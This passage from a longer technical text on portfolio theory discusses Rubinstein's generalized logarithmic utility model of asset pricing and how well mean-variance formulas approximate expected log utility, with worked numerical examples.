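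Rubinstein had a better argument, which is that a model can contradict itself if it assumes a process for returns and also lets investors choose portfolios. Barr Rosenberg and James Ohlson showed this in 1976 for models in which returns have the same distribution every period and all investors hold the same mix of risky assets. Suppose two stocks each make up half of the market, and one doubles in price while the other's price does not change. The first stock is now two-thirds of the market, but the distribution of future returns has not changed, so every investor still wants to hold half in each. Everyone tries to sell the first stock and nobody will buy it. With a fixed number of shares, the assumptions are consistent only if all risky securities have identical returns in every period, which leaves a model with one risky security. Rubinstein counts the two-fund version of Merton's 1973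 model among those with this contradiction.

A model that restricts only tastes avoids the contradiction, because returns are a result of the model instead of an assumption. However, assuming that everyone has log utility is at least as strong as assuming normal returns, and it is harder to check directly.

### How prices follow from the choices of log investors

Take a single future date. Investor i has wealth wᵢ and gives state s the probability pᵢ(s). A claim that pays one unit of consumption in state s costs q(s). The investor chooses Cᵢ(s), consumption in each state, to maximize Σ pᵢ(s) ln(Aᵢ + Cᵢ(s)), subject to the budget Σ q(s)Cᵢ(s) = wᵢ. At the best choice, the last unit of money spent adds the same expected utility in every state, so pᵢ(s)/[q(s)(Aᵢ + Cᵢ(s))] is the same number for all s. Therefore

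Aᵢ + Cᵢ(s) = vᵢ × pᵢ(s)/q(s),

where vᵢ does not vary across states. Multiplying both sides by q(s) and adding over states gives vᵢ = wᵢ + AᵢB, where B is the price of a bond that pays one unit in every state. This sum is the investor's adjusted wealth. If A is −20, it is the money left over after buying bonds that pay 20 for certain.

Now add the equation over all investors. Let C(s) be total consumption in state s, A the sum of the Aᵢ, and v the sum of the vᵢ. Then

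q(s) = v × p(s)/(A + C(s)), where p(s) = Σ (vᵢ/v) pᵢ(s).

State prices differ from one another only because of differences in the total consumption available in each state and in the average probability investors assign to it, weighted by their adjusted wealth. The same formula would hold if a single investor with utility ln(A + C) and beliefs p(s) owned the whole market, which solves the aggregation problem.

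Rubinstein's *An aggregation theorem for securities markets* (1974) had already derived the wealth-weighted average for pure log utility, where every Aᵢ is zero and the weights are shares of wealth. Alan Kraus and Robert Litzenberger also derived it in 1975, and worked out a pure log model with consumption over many periods. They presented this model as a serious competitor to the CAPM because it was simpler to derive, allowed investors to disagree and did not assume normality. Its one-period pricing relation also stays the same when investment opportunities change at random from period to period.

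In the pure log case, the market's gross return in state s is C(s)/v, and the state price q(s) is the probability of the state divided by that return. The price of any security is therefore the expected ratio of its payoff to the market's gross return. In a second 1976 paper, on the valuation of uncertain income streams, Rubinstein extended this rule to income received over many dates by dividing each payment by the market's cumulative return up to that date, taking expected values and adding them up.

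### The constant A and relative risk aversion

Absolute risk aversion is 1/(A + C), which falls as consumption rises, whatever A is. Relative risk aversion is C/(A + C), or 1 − A/(A + C), so it is always 1 when A is zero. When A is negative, relative risk aversion is above 1 and falls toward 1 as consumption grows. When A is positive, it is below 1 and rises toward 1. An investor with A = −20 has a relative risk aversion of 1.5 when consuming 60 and 1.22 when consuming 110. With A = 20, the figures are 0.75 and 0.85.

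A negative A is naturally read as a subsistence level. The investor with A = −20 must have more than 20 in every state, because utility falls without limit as consumption approaches 20. A positive A could stand for a person's own economic value, as Thorp proposed, but the formula then allows negative consumption, which can give nonsensical results for poor investors.

### A market with two investors

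Suppose total consumption will be 100 in a bad state or 200 in a good state, with equal probability. Jones has A = 0, Smith has A = −20, and they have equal adjusted wealth. Smith's subsistence requirement uses up 20 in either state, which leaves 80 or 180 to divide equally. Jones therefore consumes 40 or 90, and Smith consumes 60 or 110.

The state prices are proportional to 0.5/80 and 0.5/180, so a claim on the bad state costs 2.25 times as much as a claim on the good state. With a safe interest rate of zero, the two claims cost 0.692 and 0.308, and the market is worth 130.8. Its expected payoff is 150, so its expected return is 14.7%. If neither investor had a subsistence requirement (A = 0 for both), the price ratio would be 2 and the expected return would be 12.5%.

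Jones and Smith can get these amounts without trading claims on separate states. Each holds half of the market, and that half pays 50 or 100. Jones also owes 10, and Smith also holds a bond that pays 10. When investors agree on the probabilities, each one's consumption is a straight-line function of total consumption, so they need only the market portfolio and a safe asset.

In the same market, a positive A can lead to negative consumption. At these prices, a small investor with A = 20 and wealth of 5 has adjusted wealth of 25, and the formula sets consumption at 20.6 in the good state and −1.9 in the bad one. Since consumption cannot be negative, the investor has to choose differently, and the simple sharing rule no longer holds for that person.

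### Disagreement and consensus beliefs

If Jones instead gives the good state a probability of 0.6 and Smith gives it 0.4, the weighted average is still 0.5, because their adjusted wealth is equal. Prices therefore do not change, and someone who saw only the prices could not tell that the two disagreed. Their consumption does change. Jones now consumes 32 in the bad state and 108 in the good state, while Smith consumes 68 and 92.

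In 1975 Rubinstein introduced the term consensus beliefs for the probabilities that would leave all prices unchanged if everybody held them. He used the idea to define an efficient market as one where investors who shared everything they knew, until they agreed completely, would arrive at the beliefs already implied by prices. Prices in such a market fully reflect all information. He admits that the 1975 paper gave no way to carry out this experiment. Generalized log utility at least gives an explicit formula for the consensus, which depends on which investors are rich.

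The weights also change as bets pay off. After a good state, Jones holds 60% of adjusted wealth, so if the same bet is repeated and opinions haven't changed, the consensus probability of the good state is 0.52. After a bad state it is 0.48. If the investors are equally patient, the consensus changes exactly as the beliefs of a statistician would if he started with even odds on the two opinions and updated by Bayes' rule. This result is attractive because the consensus responds to outcomes even though neither investor's opinion changes.

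Prices do not necessarily become correct as traders gain and lose money. In the economy of *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), prices also imply a probability that is the wealth-weighted average of people's beliefs, while the true probability is the unweighted average. People's wealth comes to depend on their beliefs, so the two averages can differ however large the population is. Stephen Figlewski studied a similar process in 1978, in a series of markets resembling a day of horse races. Badly informed traders lose money at first, while the price gives their information too much weight. As they get poorer, the price gives it too little weight, and they stop losing to the better informed. They tend to stay in the market, and the price stays near the rational one without settling on it.

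Disagreement also explains why anyone in this model would want options. An investor who gives higher probabilities than others do to both very good and very bad outcomes will want to consume relatively more in them. No combination of the market portfolio and bonds pays off this way, but options on the market portfolio can.

### The annuity as a separate fund

With only one future date, Smith can cover the subsistence requirement with a one-period bond. With many dates, Smith needs 20 at each. Smith can secure these payments with a default-free annuity, an equally weighted portfolio of zero-coupon bonds of every maturity, each of which makes a single payment when it matures. Buying one-year bonds and replacing them every year would not secure the payments, because interest rates may fall before the next purchase.

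Suppose a payment of 1 costs 0.95 today if it is made after one year, 0.90 after two and 0.85 after three. An annuity paying 20 a year for three years then costs 20 × (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85) = 54. Suppose also that Smith will live for three more years and has 154 to invest. Smith spends 54 on the annuity and manages the other 100 as a pure log investor would. An investor with a positive A instead borrows by selling an annuity. Because investors who share the same beliefs manage the remainder in the same way, they all hold combinations of the market portfolio and annuities.

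In Merton's 1973 model, investors also hold an extra portfolio to protect themselves against changes in investment opportunities, but the model leaves its contents unspecified. In Rubinstein's model, the extra portfolio consists of default-free bonds. He regards this as the first equilibrium model to explain why people want such bonds in different maturities, and he suggests that a default-free annuity would be among the first funds worth offering in an economy, alongside the market portfolio.

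The result depends on the utility function. In 1981 Rubinstein worked out a similar economy with three dates and exponential utility, where investors need a third fund that holds long-term bonds and sells short-term ones. More patient investors buy this fund and less patient investors sell it, because more patient investors care more about changes in future investment terms. Log investors don't need the third fund, because their best portfolio for the coming period doesn't depend on later opportunities.

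### Limited liability and the random walk

Shareholders have limited liability, so a share can never be worth less than zero. Normally distributed returns allow losses greater than the whole investment, so a CAPM justified by them is inconsistent with limited liability for the market as a whole. Kraus and Litzenberger pointed out that the log model does not have this problem. A pure log investor buys a positive amount of consumption in every state, so total consumption is positive too. In the generalized model, total consumption must exceed −A in every state, where A is the sum over investors, so the market's payoff is certain to be positive if A is zero or negative. This restriction is severe, because in the two-investor market every possible state must have total consumption above 20, and the price of a claim on a state rises without limit as consumption in it approaches 20.

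The random walk result can be illustrated with the case where the Aᵢ add up to zero and investors have the same beliefs. If investors also live forever and value each year's utility at 0.96 times the previous year's, the market portfolio is always worth 24 times current consumption, because 0.96/0.04 = 24. The market's gross return is consumption's growth factor times 25/24, so market returns are independent over time if and only if consumption growth is. In that case next year's interest rate is also known today, so bonds of all maturities have the same return over the coming year, and the term structure is unbiased. In the second 1976 paper, Rubinstein proved that independent growth is sufficient for independent market returns and an unbiased term structure under any power utility. He believes this may have been the first time anyone derived a random walk in the market from equilibrium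 instead of assuming it.

The constant ratio of 24 is hard to believe. With a constant ratio, good news about future growth does not raise the value of the market relative to current consumption, because log investors discount the extra growth at a correspondingly higher rate. The market's return must also vary exactly as much, in proportional terms, as consumption growth. Rubinstein considers this the essence of what economists later called the equity premium puzzle.

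If the Aᵢ do not add up to zero, the market no longer follows a random walk even when consumption growth is independent. In the two-investor market the expected return was 14.7%, but it would be 12.7% if total consumption were ten times as large, at 1,000 or 2,000, because Smith's requirement of 20 would hardly matter. The risk premium falls as the economy grows, so an investor could predict part of the market's return from the level of consumption.

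### Does the model need complete markets?

Rubinstein's model assumes that everyone can buy a claim on every state of the world, which nobody can do. But if investors agree about probabilities and own only securities, they want only the market portfolio and annuities, so no other markets need to exist.

Gerber, Hens and Woehrmann (2010), in *Dynamic General Equilibrium and T-Period Fund Separation*, prove a similar result without assuming complete markets. Their investors have pure log utility and the same correct beliefs but may differ in patience, and they trade any number of dividend-paying assets over many periods. If each investor starts with a share of the whole market, there is an equilibrium in which they all hold the same portfolio at every date and differ only in how much they consume. This equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no reallocation could make one investor better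 off without making another worse off.

The shared portfolio weights each asset by its expected share of total dividends when that share is constant. If the share is always 30%, every investor keeps 30% of invested wealth in the asset, and it makes up 30% of the market's value. This rule generalizes Kelly's way of betting on horses to a market in which investors set the prices.

The proof relies on each investor starting with a share of the market, and wages break this condition. A worker who cannot insure against a pay cut unrelated to the stock market consumes less when it happens. Investors' marginal utilities then no longer move together, and the derivation of a single representative investor fails. Disagreement has a similar effect, because investors who disagree about how likely many states are want many different claims. Complete markets are therefore a mild assumption when investors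 agree and their wealth is all in securities, but a strong one when their beliefs differ, which Rubinstein counted among the cases the model had the advantage of covering.

### What happens when investors have different utility functions?

Rubinstein's investors may differ in A, but they must all have logarithmic utility. Each investor's risk tolerance is therefore A + C, which rises one for one with consumption, C.

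The model allows less variety in risk aversion than it seems to. An investor with a subsistence level of 100 has a relative risk aversion of 5 only when consuming 125, where a 20% fall would bring consumption down to subsistence. At a consumption of 200 it is 2, and at 1,000 it is 1.1. Rich investors in this model are all about equally risk-averse, so it can't represent a wealthy person with a relative risk aversion anywhere near the top of Toda's range of 2 to 5.

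Gollier (2003), in *Who should we believe?*, worked out what happens to the average belief when the assumption is relaxed. When people who disagree share risks efficiently, each person's belief influences the group's collective probability in proportion to that person's risk tolerance. These weights are independent of the group's wealth only if everyone's risk tolerance is linear in consumption with the same slope. For example, if two investors with constant relative risk aversions of 1 and 2 each consume 1, their risk tolerances are 1 and ½, and the first investor's belief has two-thirds of the weight. If total consumption rises from 2 to 6, efficient sharing gives the first investor 4 and the second 2. Their tolerances are then 4 and 1, and the first investor's weight rises to four-fifths, so no single set of consensus probabilities works at every level of wealth.

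Gollier also shows that averaging the probabilities, as in Rubinstein's formula, is efficient only if all members have log utility. With identical power utility and relative risk aversion above 1, disagreement by itself lowers the collective probability. Suppose two investors with relative risk aversion 2 and equal weights compare two states that have the same total consumption. Both assign the first state a probability of 0.5, but one assigns the second 0.2 and the other assigns it 0.8. Log investors would price the two states equally, whereas these investors price the second 10% lower. In one of Gollier's simulations, disagreement about the likelihood of a boom quadruples the equity premium, while disagreement about a crash reduces it, and log utility rules out such effects by assumption.

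Mixing utility functions also causes problems over time. Gerber and colleagues show that investors who share the same power utility, other than log utility, all hold the same portfolio at every date only if they are equally patient. In their counterexample, two investors have relative risk aversion 2 and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.9. If they held the same portfolio, the impatient one would want about 52% of it in the first of two assets and the patient one about 41%. Log investors are the only ones whose choice of assets doesn't depend on their patience, because only they ignore what comes after the next period. However, the general power model with equal patience fits stock prices better than the log model. Gerber and colleagues estimated relative risk aversion of about 0.55 from 17 large American stocks and rejected the log value of 1.

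Generalized log utility was therefore a good candidate in 1976 for the richest model anyone could solve, but economists have since solved richer ones. Cvitanić, Jouini and colleagues (2011), in *Financial Markets Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Agents*, analyze an economy whose investors differ in beliefs, risk aversion and patience all at once. Bhamra and Uppal (2010) obtain closed-form solutions for such an economy with power utility, including each investor's portfolio, the stock price and the term structure of interest rates. Rubinstein's model still has the advantage of simplicity. His formulas take a few lines to derive, have a clear meaning, and are a convenient benchmark for seeing what other preferences add.

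### Additive utility over time

Rubinstein's investors add up the utility of each date's consumption, so what they consumed last year has no effect on what they want this year, and A stays the same as they get richer. The model therefore excludes people who have grown used to a high standard of living and would suffer from losing it. It also excludes a subsistence level that rises with average income, which would keep the risk premium from shrinking as the economy grows.

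Additive utility also ties an investor's dislike of gambles to the investor's dislike of uneven consumption over time, because the curvature of the utility function determines both. Suppose there is no uncertainty, the interest rate is r, and investors value next year's utility at β times this year's. A pure log investor then plans for consumption to grow by a factor of β(1 + r), so a 1% rise in 1 + r raises the planned growth factor by 1%. The investor with a subsistence level of 100 who consumes 125 applies the same rule to the 25 above subsistence, so the growth factor for total consumption rises by only about 0.2%. This investor has a relative risk aversion of 5 and is therefore one-fifth as willing as the log investor to shift consumption over time.

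Rationality does not require these two traits to go together. Someone may refuse a risky investment and still be happy to spend little now and a lot in ten years. Economists have developed utility functions that separate the two, and *Behavior under risk* (1992) reviews theories of utility over time and their use in models of consumption and asset prices.

Under pure log utility, a higher return on savings has two effects that cancel exactly. It makes future consumption cheaper, which is a reason to save more, and it makes the investor richer, which is a reason to save less. An investor with 30 more years to live after this one and a discount factor of 0.96 therefore spends 5.6% of wealth this year, whatever returns the market offers.

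## Why mean and variance nearly determine expected log utility

Rubinstein's formulas describe a whole market, but a single log investor who takes prices as given still has to find the portfolio with the highest expected log return. Expected log return depends on the entire distribution of returns, so in the 1970s the search took a lot of computing. *Portfolio Selection in a Lognormal Market* (1976) explains that with many assets, a computer had to evaluate several integrals at every step. Economists therefore looked for a simpler function to maximize, and the most popular candidates use only the mean and the variance.

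### The two formulas and the terms they drop

Let R be a portfolio's net return, E its mean and V its variance, and write E[·] with brackets for an expected value. For returns between −100% and 100%,

ln(1 + R) = R − R²/2 + R³/3 − R⁴/4 + …

The expected value of R² is V + E². Taking expected values and dropping every power above the second gives the around-zero formula:

E[ln(1 + R)] ≈ E − (E² + V)/2.

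The alternative is to measure wealth from its expected level. Write 1 + R as (1 + E)(1 + D), where D = (R − E)/(1 + E) is the gap between final wealth and expected wealth, as a fraction of expected wealth. Then ln(1 + R) = ln(1 + E) + ln(1 + D). Since D has mean zero and variance V/(1 + E)², expanding ln(1 + D) to the second power gives the around-mean formula:

E[ln(1 + R)] ≈ ln(1 + E) − V/(2(1 + E)²).

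The next two terms of this series are + (skewness × c³)/3 and − (kurtosis × c⁴)/4, where c = √V/(1 + E) is the standard deviation as a fraction of expected wealth. Skewness is the average cube of the deviations from the mean, measured in standard deviations, and is negative when the largest deviations are mostly losses. Kurtosis is the average fourth power. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme returns are more common. A log investor therefore likes positive skewness and dislikes kurtosis, but both matter little when c is small. For a monthly return with c = 0.05, a skewness of −0.5 and a kurtosis of 10, the variance term is 0.00125, and the next two terms together add 3% to it. For an annual return with c = 0.2, a skewness of −0.5 and a kurtosis of 4, they add 15%.

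The around-zero series converges only if every possible net return is above −100% and at most 100%. The around-mean series converges only if every possible gross return is above zero and at most twice the mean. Convergence doesn't guarantee that two terms are accurate enough, but if final wealth always stays within a fraction m of its expected value, the around-mean formula is off by at most m³/(3(1 − m)). This bound is about 0.0004 for m = 0.1 and 0.083 for m = 0.5.

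Three gambles show how the error grows. Each has two equally likely outcomes and a mean return of 10%.

| Gross returns | Variance | Exact expected log return | Around-mean formula | Around-zero formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 or 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.0785 | 0.0788 | 0.0750 |
| 1.9 or 0.3 | 0.64 | −0.281 | −0.169 | −0.225 |
| 2.19 or 0.01 | 1.19 | −1.911 | −0.396 | −0.499 |

For the mildest gamble, the around-mean formula is almost exact, while the around-zero formula is 0.0035 too low. The around-mean formula omits the skewness term, which is zero here because both outcomes are equally far from the mean. The around-zero formula omits a term proportional to the average of R³, which is positive because the gain is larger than the loss.

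When the outcomes are 1.9 and 0.3, the around-zero formula is closer, but only because the terms it omits partly cancel. The cubic term is +0.064 and the fourth-power term is −0.112. For a symmetric gamble, the terms missing from the around-mean formula are all negative, so they add up. Markowitz (2012), in *Topics in Applied Investment Management*, describes the around-mean formula as usually the better of the two, and this gamble is an exception.

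Both formulas fail badly when the outcomes are 2.19 and 0.01. The around-mean series still converges, because 2.19 is just under twice the mean, but it takes more than a hundred non-zero terms to come within 1% of the right answer. The around-zero series diverges, because one of the net returns is 119%. The formulas fail because of the 0.01 outcome, since the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero and no quadratic function does.

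### Loistl's objection to the Taylor series

Adding a skewness term to the formulas can make them much less accurate. Hassett, Sears and Trennepohl give an example in *Asset Preference and the Measurement of Expected Utility* (1982). Each year one of five securities, chosen at random, returns 5.2 times the investment and the other four return 0.2 times. An investor who holds all five equally gets 1.2 for certain, with a log return of 0.182. An investor who holds only one has an expected log return of −0.958. The around-mean formula puts this at −1.207, which is inaccurate but still leads to the right choice. Adding the skewness term changes the estimate to +1.108, so an investor who relied on it would put everything into one security. The payoff of 5.2 is far more than twice the mean, and beyond that point the series does not converge to the logarithm. The cubic approximation also curves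 upward at high returns, so it favors risk there, while the logarithm penalizes it.

Otto Loistl had made a broader criticism in *The Erroneous Approximation of Expected Utility by Means of a Taylor Series Expansion* (1976). He concluded that the mean-variance formula is "not a good approximation of the expected value of utility at all", but he also found it more accurate than any of the longer series he tried.

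Markowitz replied that Loistl had entered a 30% gain or loss as R = 30 or −30 instead of 0.3 or −0.3. For R = 0.3, ln(1 + R) is 0.262, and the first two terms of its series around zero give 0.255. For R = 30, a gain of 3,000%, the logarithm is 3.43, but the first two terms give −420, and adding the third gives 8,580. Hassett and colleagues did not mention the units but reached a compatible diagnosis, that Loistl's returns lay outside the region where the series converges. They pointed to gambles inside that region for which the mean-variance formula is nearly exact.

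They also wrote that more terms always improve the approximation inside that region, which is slightly too strong. Adding terms improves it eventually, but a single extra term can make it worse. For a Kelly stake on the 60% coin, the exact expected log return is 0.02014. The first two terms of the series around zero give 0.02000, three give 0.02053 and four give 0.02013.

### From utility levels to portfolios

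An investor can use the formula to pick a good portfolio even if it gets the level of utility wrong, because an error that is the same for every portfolio doesn't change their ranking. Both formulas rank the three gambles in the table correctly, even though they overstate the expected log utility of the worst one by about 1.5. They can misrank portfolios with very different tails. A log investor would rather lose half of their wealth for certain, a log return of −0.693, than take the gamble on 2.19 or 0.01, but both formulas rank the gamble higher.

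The around-mean formula rises with the mean and falls with the variance, and so does the around-zero formula as long as the mean return is below 100%. A portfolio that maximizes either formula is therefore mean-variance efficient. The remaining question is whether the portfolio that maximizes expected log utility itself is close to the one that maximizes the approximation.

A stake of f on the 60% coin returns f or −f, so the mean is 0.2f and R² is always f². The around-zero formula becomes 0.2f − f²/2, which is highest at f = 0.2, exactly the Kelly fraction. The two match only because the bet pays even money. The slope of the true expected log return is (0.2 − f)/(1 − f²) and the slope of the formula is 0.2 − f, so both reach zero at the same stake. If the bet instead pays two to one and wins with probability 0.4, the Kelly fraction is 0.1 and the formula gives 0.091.

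Many textbooks use a shorter rule, the mean minus half the variance. The variance of the coin bet is f² − (0.2f)² = 0.96f², so this rule maximizes 0.2f − 0.48f² and gives a stake of 0.208. This is 0.008 above the optimal stake and lowers the growth rate by only 0.2%. Maximizing the full around-mean formula gives 0.228, which lowers the growth rate by 2%. The full formula does worse here because a bet that usually wins has negative skewness around its mean, which the formula omits.

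The difference between 0.2 and 0.208 comes from measuring risk from two starting points. Variance measures how far outcomes lie from the portfolio's own mean. The second moment, E[R²] = V + E², measures how far they lie from no change in wealth, which is what the investor gets by not betting. Whelan argues that the second moment is the right measure for deciding how much to invest, because the alternative to a risky position is the safe asset. He also identifies a flaw in the usual derivation from the around-mean formula. That formula evaluates the curvature of utility at expected wealth, which changes with the portfolio, and textbooks get their simple answer by ignoring that change.

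Whelan shows that, with several risky assets, replacing the covariance matrix with the matrix of second moments leaves the mix of assets unchanged and multiplies every holding by 1/(1 + S²), where S is the highest available Sharpe ratio. For the coin, S² is 0.042, so the factor is 0.96 and the holding falls from 0.208 to 0.2. For a century of monthly American returns, he finds S² of about 0.03, so the choice of matrix changes the amount invested by roughly 3%.

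The second-moment rule, which Whelan calls the correct one, does solve the quadratic problem he poses, but it isn't always closer than the variance rule to what a log investor wants. For example, a log investor who can borrow freely to buy the asset that returns 1.3 or 0.9 should stake 3.33 times their wealth. The variance rule gives 2.5 and the second-moment rule gives 2.

Terms beyond the second moment had a modest effect in his data. When he added the third and fourth powers to the log investor's problem, the total risky position fell by about 6% for a choice between stocks and bonds and by 9% for a choice among ten industry portfolios, while the mix of assets barely changed.

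### Why shorter holding periods help

Over short periods, the mean and variance of returns both grow roughly in proportion to time, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of time. An annual standard deviation of 20% corresponds to a monthly one of about 5.8%. If the shape of the distribution stays the same, the variance term in the formula is proportional to the period length h, the skewness term to h^(3/2) and the kurtosis term to h². Going from annual to monthly periods cuts the skewness term by a factor of 3.5 relative to the variance term, and the kurtosis term by a factor of 12. The squared mean is also proportional to h², so over short periods the second moment and the variance are almost equal.

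To see the effect on portfolios, suppose a safe asset returns nothing and a risky asset returns 4% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20% and two equally likely outcomes in each period. The table compares the share of wealth that a log investor should put in the risky asset with the share that each rule gives.

| Holding period | Possible returns | Exact log portfolio | Around-zero formula | Mean divided by variance |
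|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | +24% or −16% | 1.042 | 0.962 | 1 |
| One month | +6.1% or −5.4% | 1.003 | 0.997 | 1 |
| One trading day | +1.28% or −1.25% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 |

Samuelson (1970) proved the general version in *The Fundamental Approximation Theorem of Portfolio Analysis*. He considered what he called compact families of returns, which shrink toward a riskless outcome in the way just described. As they shrink, the best portfolio for any smooth concave utility function converges to the mean-variance solution, and using more moments speeds up the convergence. The theorem does not establish how short a period must be for a given accuracy.

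James Ohlson studied the same limit in *The asymptotic validity of quadratic utility as the trading interval approaches zero* (1975). His *Quadratic Approximations of the Portfolio Selection Problem* (1977) derived quadratic approximations even for returns with infinite means and variances, whereas Samuelson had assumed finite moments.

### Merton's exact case

If the trading interval shrinks all the way to zero, the approximation can become exact. Merton (1971), in *Optimum Consumption and Portfolio Rules in a Continuous-Time Model*, assumed that investors trade continuously at no cost and that asset prices follow geometric Brownian motion, which means that percentage price changes are continuous, random and independent over time, with a constant mean and variance per unit of time. Over a very short interval dt, a portfolio's return then has mean μ dt and variance σ² dt. The square of the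 random part can be replaced by σ² dt, and all higher powers are too small to matter. Applying the second-order expansion of the logarithm gives an expected growth rate of exactly

μ − σ²/2.

For the asset in the table, the log investor stakes 0.04/0.2² = 1, and mean minus half the variance is the true objective.

Merton also proved that, under the same assumptions, investors with any concave utility function are content to hold a mix of two mutual funds, one of which can be the safe asset. The other is then the tangency portfolio, calculated from instantaneous means and variances. Its composition doesn't depend on any investor's preferences, wealth or age. Tobin's rules thus hold without quadratic utility or normally distributed prices. Prices in the model are lognormal, so they can never fall below zero.

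The result depends on prices moving without jumps, and the same paper gives an example with jumps. An investor divides wealth between a stock with a lognormal price and a bond that pays a promised rate of interest until it defaults at a random time and becomes worthless. Suppose the stock's expected return is 2 percentage points above the promised rate, its standard deviation is 20%, and the bond defaults at a rate of 1% a year. Without default risk, a log investor would hold 50% in the stock. With default risk, Merton's formula gives 80.9%, and a mean-variance calculation that includes default in the bond's mean and variance gives 80.0%. The error is small, but trading more often doesn't reduce it. Over shorter periods default becomes less likely but still destroys the bond's entire value, so the skewness term shrinks no faster than the variance term and the assumption about shape fails.

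### Lognormal returns over a fixed period

Many investors rebalance monthly or yearly rather than continuously. Bodnar, Ivasiuk and colleagues treat that case in *Mean-Variance Efficiency of Optimal Power and Logarithmic Utility Portfolios* (2018). They assume that the portfolio's gross return over the period is approximately lognormal. If it has mean X and variance V, then

E[ln(1 + R)] = ln X − ½ ln(1 + V/X²).

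For a lognormal return, the expected log return is an exact function of the mean X and variance V, and for small V/X² it is nearly the same as the around-mean formula. The shape of the distribution can still matter considerably. A lognormal return with a mean of 1.1 and a variance of 0.64 has an expected log return of −0.117, while an equal-odds gamble on 1.9 or 0.3 has the same mean and variance but an expected log return of −0.281.

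Bodnar and colleagues use this function to derive explicit portfolio weights for an investor who holds only risky assets. The resulting portfolio lies on the minimum-variance frontier. It is efficient if the minimum-variance portfolio has a positive expected gross return, which is nearly always true, and if the frontier is not too steep. Its steepness is s, the squared gain in expected return divided by the added variance as one moves along the frontier away from the minimum-variance portfolio. For short holding periods, s must be at most about 1/8.

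A weighted sum of lognormal returns is not lognormal, so the assumption that portfolio returns are lognormal cannot hold exactly for every portfolio. It fails most clearly with heavy borrowing, where an investor can lose everything, which a lognormal return rules out. As leverage increases, the expected log utility given by the formula eventually rises without limit. The portfolio that Bodnar and colleagues derive is therefore only a local optimum, and the formula makes sense only where the standard deviation is small relative to the mean, as they assume.

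One study tested lognormality with 157 weekly returns on 17 German stocks from 2014 to 2017. It formed portfolios of 4 to 14 stocks for investors with relative risk aversion between 2 and 10, and in at least three quarters of cases the test did not reject lognormality at the 5% level. With so few observations, the test would miss moderate departures from lognormality, and weekly returns vary so little that a normal distribution would probably have fitted about as well.

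### When mean and variance are enough for everyone

The previous results all depend on small risks, continuous trading or a particular utility function. A stricter question is which return distributions make mean and variance sufficient for every concave utility function, however large the risks. Pulley's first paper, *A General Mean-Variance Approximation to Expected Utility for Short Holding Periods* (1981), opens with the standard answer of the time, that mean and variance are sufficient only when returns are normal or utility is quadratic.

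Gary Chamberlain showed in 1983 that investors can rank portfolios by two numbers, one for location and one for spread, under a much wider class of distributions. According to Constantinides and Malliaris's summary of his result, they can do so if returns are elliptical, meaning that the probability density depends on the returns x only through the quantity (x − m)ᵀΩ⁻¹(x − m), where m is the list of medians and Ω is a matrix that describes the spread. Equally likely combinations of returns then form ellipses around m. The class includes the normal distribution and the Student t distribution, which has fatter tails.

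Mean and variance are enough to rank portfolios when returns are elliptical, because every portfolio's return is then a shifted and stretched copy of the same symmetric random variable. If two portfolios have the same mean, the one with the larger variance has the same distribution stretched around that mean, and every investor with concave utility likes it less. This holds even when returns have fat tails. Student t returns can have high kurtosis, but every portfolio then has the same kurtosis, so kurtosis gives no investor a reason to prefer one portfolio to another with the same mean and variance.

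Elliptical distributions are symmetric, but stock returns do not appear to be. Jondeau and Rockinger (2006) cite several studies that found crashes to be more frequent than booms. In *Justifying Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection when Asset Returns Are Skewed* (2021), Schuhmacher, Kohrs and Auer proved that such asymmetry is not sufficient grounds for rejecting mean-variance analysis, though people had long treated it as such. They show that when there is a safe asset and portfolio weights, including the safe asset's, add up to one, the mean and variance determine the distribution of every portfolio's return if and only if asset returns follow a particular skew-elliptical distribution.

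One can build such returns by giving all assets a common skewed factor. Let each asset's excess return equal its expected excess return times a random variable Y with mean 1, plus elliptical noise. If Y is usually a little above 1 but occasionally very negative, the same crash lowers the return of every asset with a positive expected excess return. A portfolio's exposure to Y equals its expected excess return, so the mean determines the exposure and the variance then determines the amount of noise. Two portfolios with the same mean and variance therefore have the same skewness, and an investor who chooses a higher mean also accepts more exposure to Y. The condition fails when some assets have much more crash risk than others with the same expected return.

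Schuhmacher and colleagues report that the data do not reject their distribution for typical stock portfolios or for popular alternative investments. A less technical article, *Rehabilitating Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (2023), claims that mean-variance analysis is justified if and only if returns have this distribution. That is true if "justified" means that the analysis agrees exactly with expected utility for every investor. Markowitz's practical test requires only that some efficient portfolio come close to the best one, and compact returns can pass it without being skew-elliptical.

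These theorems are less useful to log investors than to other investors. Student t returns, like normal ones, allow losses greater than the whole investment, which leaves expected log utility undefined. The theorems apply to log utility only if returns are bounded and the investor does not borrow enough for wealth to reach zero. Under those conditions, a log investor's best portfolio is exactly efficient when returns are elliptical, and the approximation formulas are needed only to find the right point on the frontier.

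## Pulley's comparison of log-utility and mean-variance portfolios

Theorems about small risks don't establish whether the risk in a month or a year of ordinary security returns is small. Lawrence Pulley of Brandeis University studied this question. He wrote a 1980 thesis on the growth-optimal rule, published a general formula for short holding periods in 1981, and compared log-utility portfolios with mean-variance portfolios in 1983.

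### One formula for many utility functions

Pulley began *A General Mean-Variance Approximation to Expected Utility for Short Holding Periods* with the case against mean-variance analysis. There was little evidence that returns were normal, quadratic utility implied implausible preferences, and Nils Hakansson had shown that choosing an efficient portfolio in every period can have disastrous results over time. With the 60% coin, for example, every stake in a single round is mean-variance efficient, because a larger stake raises both the mean and the variance. Yet someone who always stakes half of their wealth loses about 3.3% of it per round in the long run.

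Objections like these had led several writers to recommend more realistic utility functions, and Pulley described the logarithm as a popular choice. He cited Rubinstein's 1976 paper and noted that a log investor's best policy is myopic, so comparing one-period portfolios is enough even for someone with a long horizon.

A short derivation connects any smooth utility function to mean and variance. Expand the utility of final wealth to second order around current wealth W₀:

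u(W₀ + W₀R) ≈ u(W₀) + u'(W₀)W₀R + ½u''(W₀)W₀²R².

Subtracting u(W₀) and dividing by u'(W₀)W₀ doesn't change how the investor ranks portfolios, and it leaves R − (g/2)R², where g is relative risk aversion at current wealth. The expected value is E − (g/2)(V + E²). Over a short period E² is tiny compared with V, so the investor approximately maximizes

E − (g/2)V.

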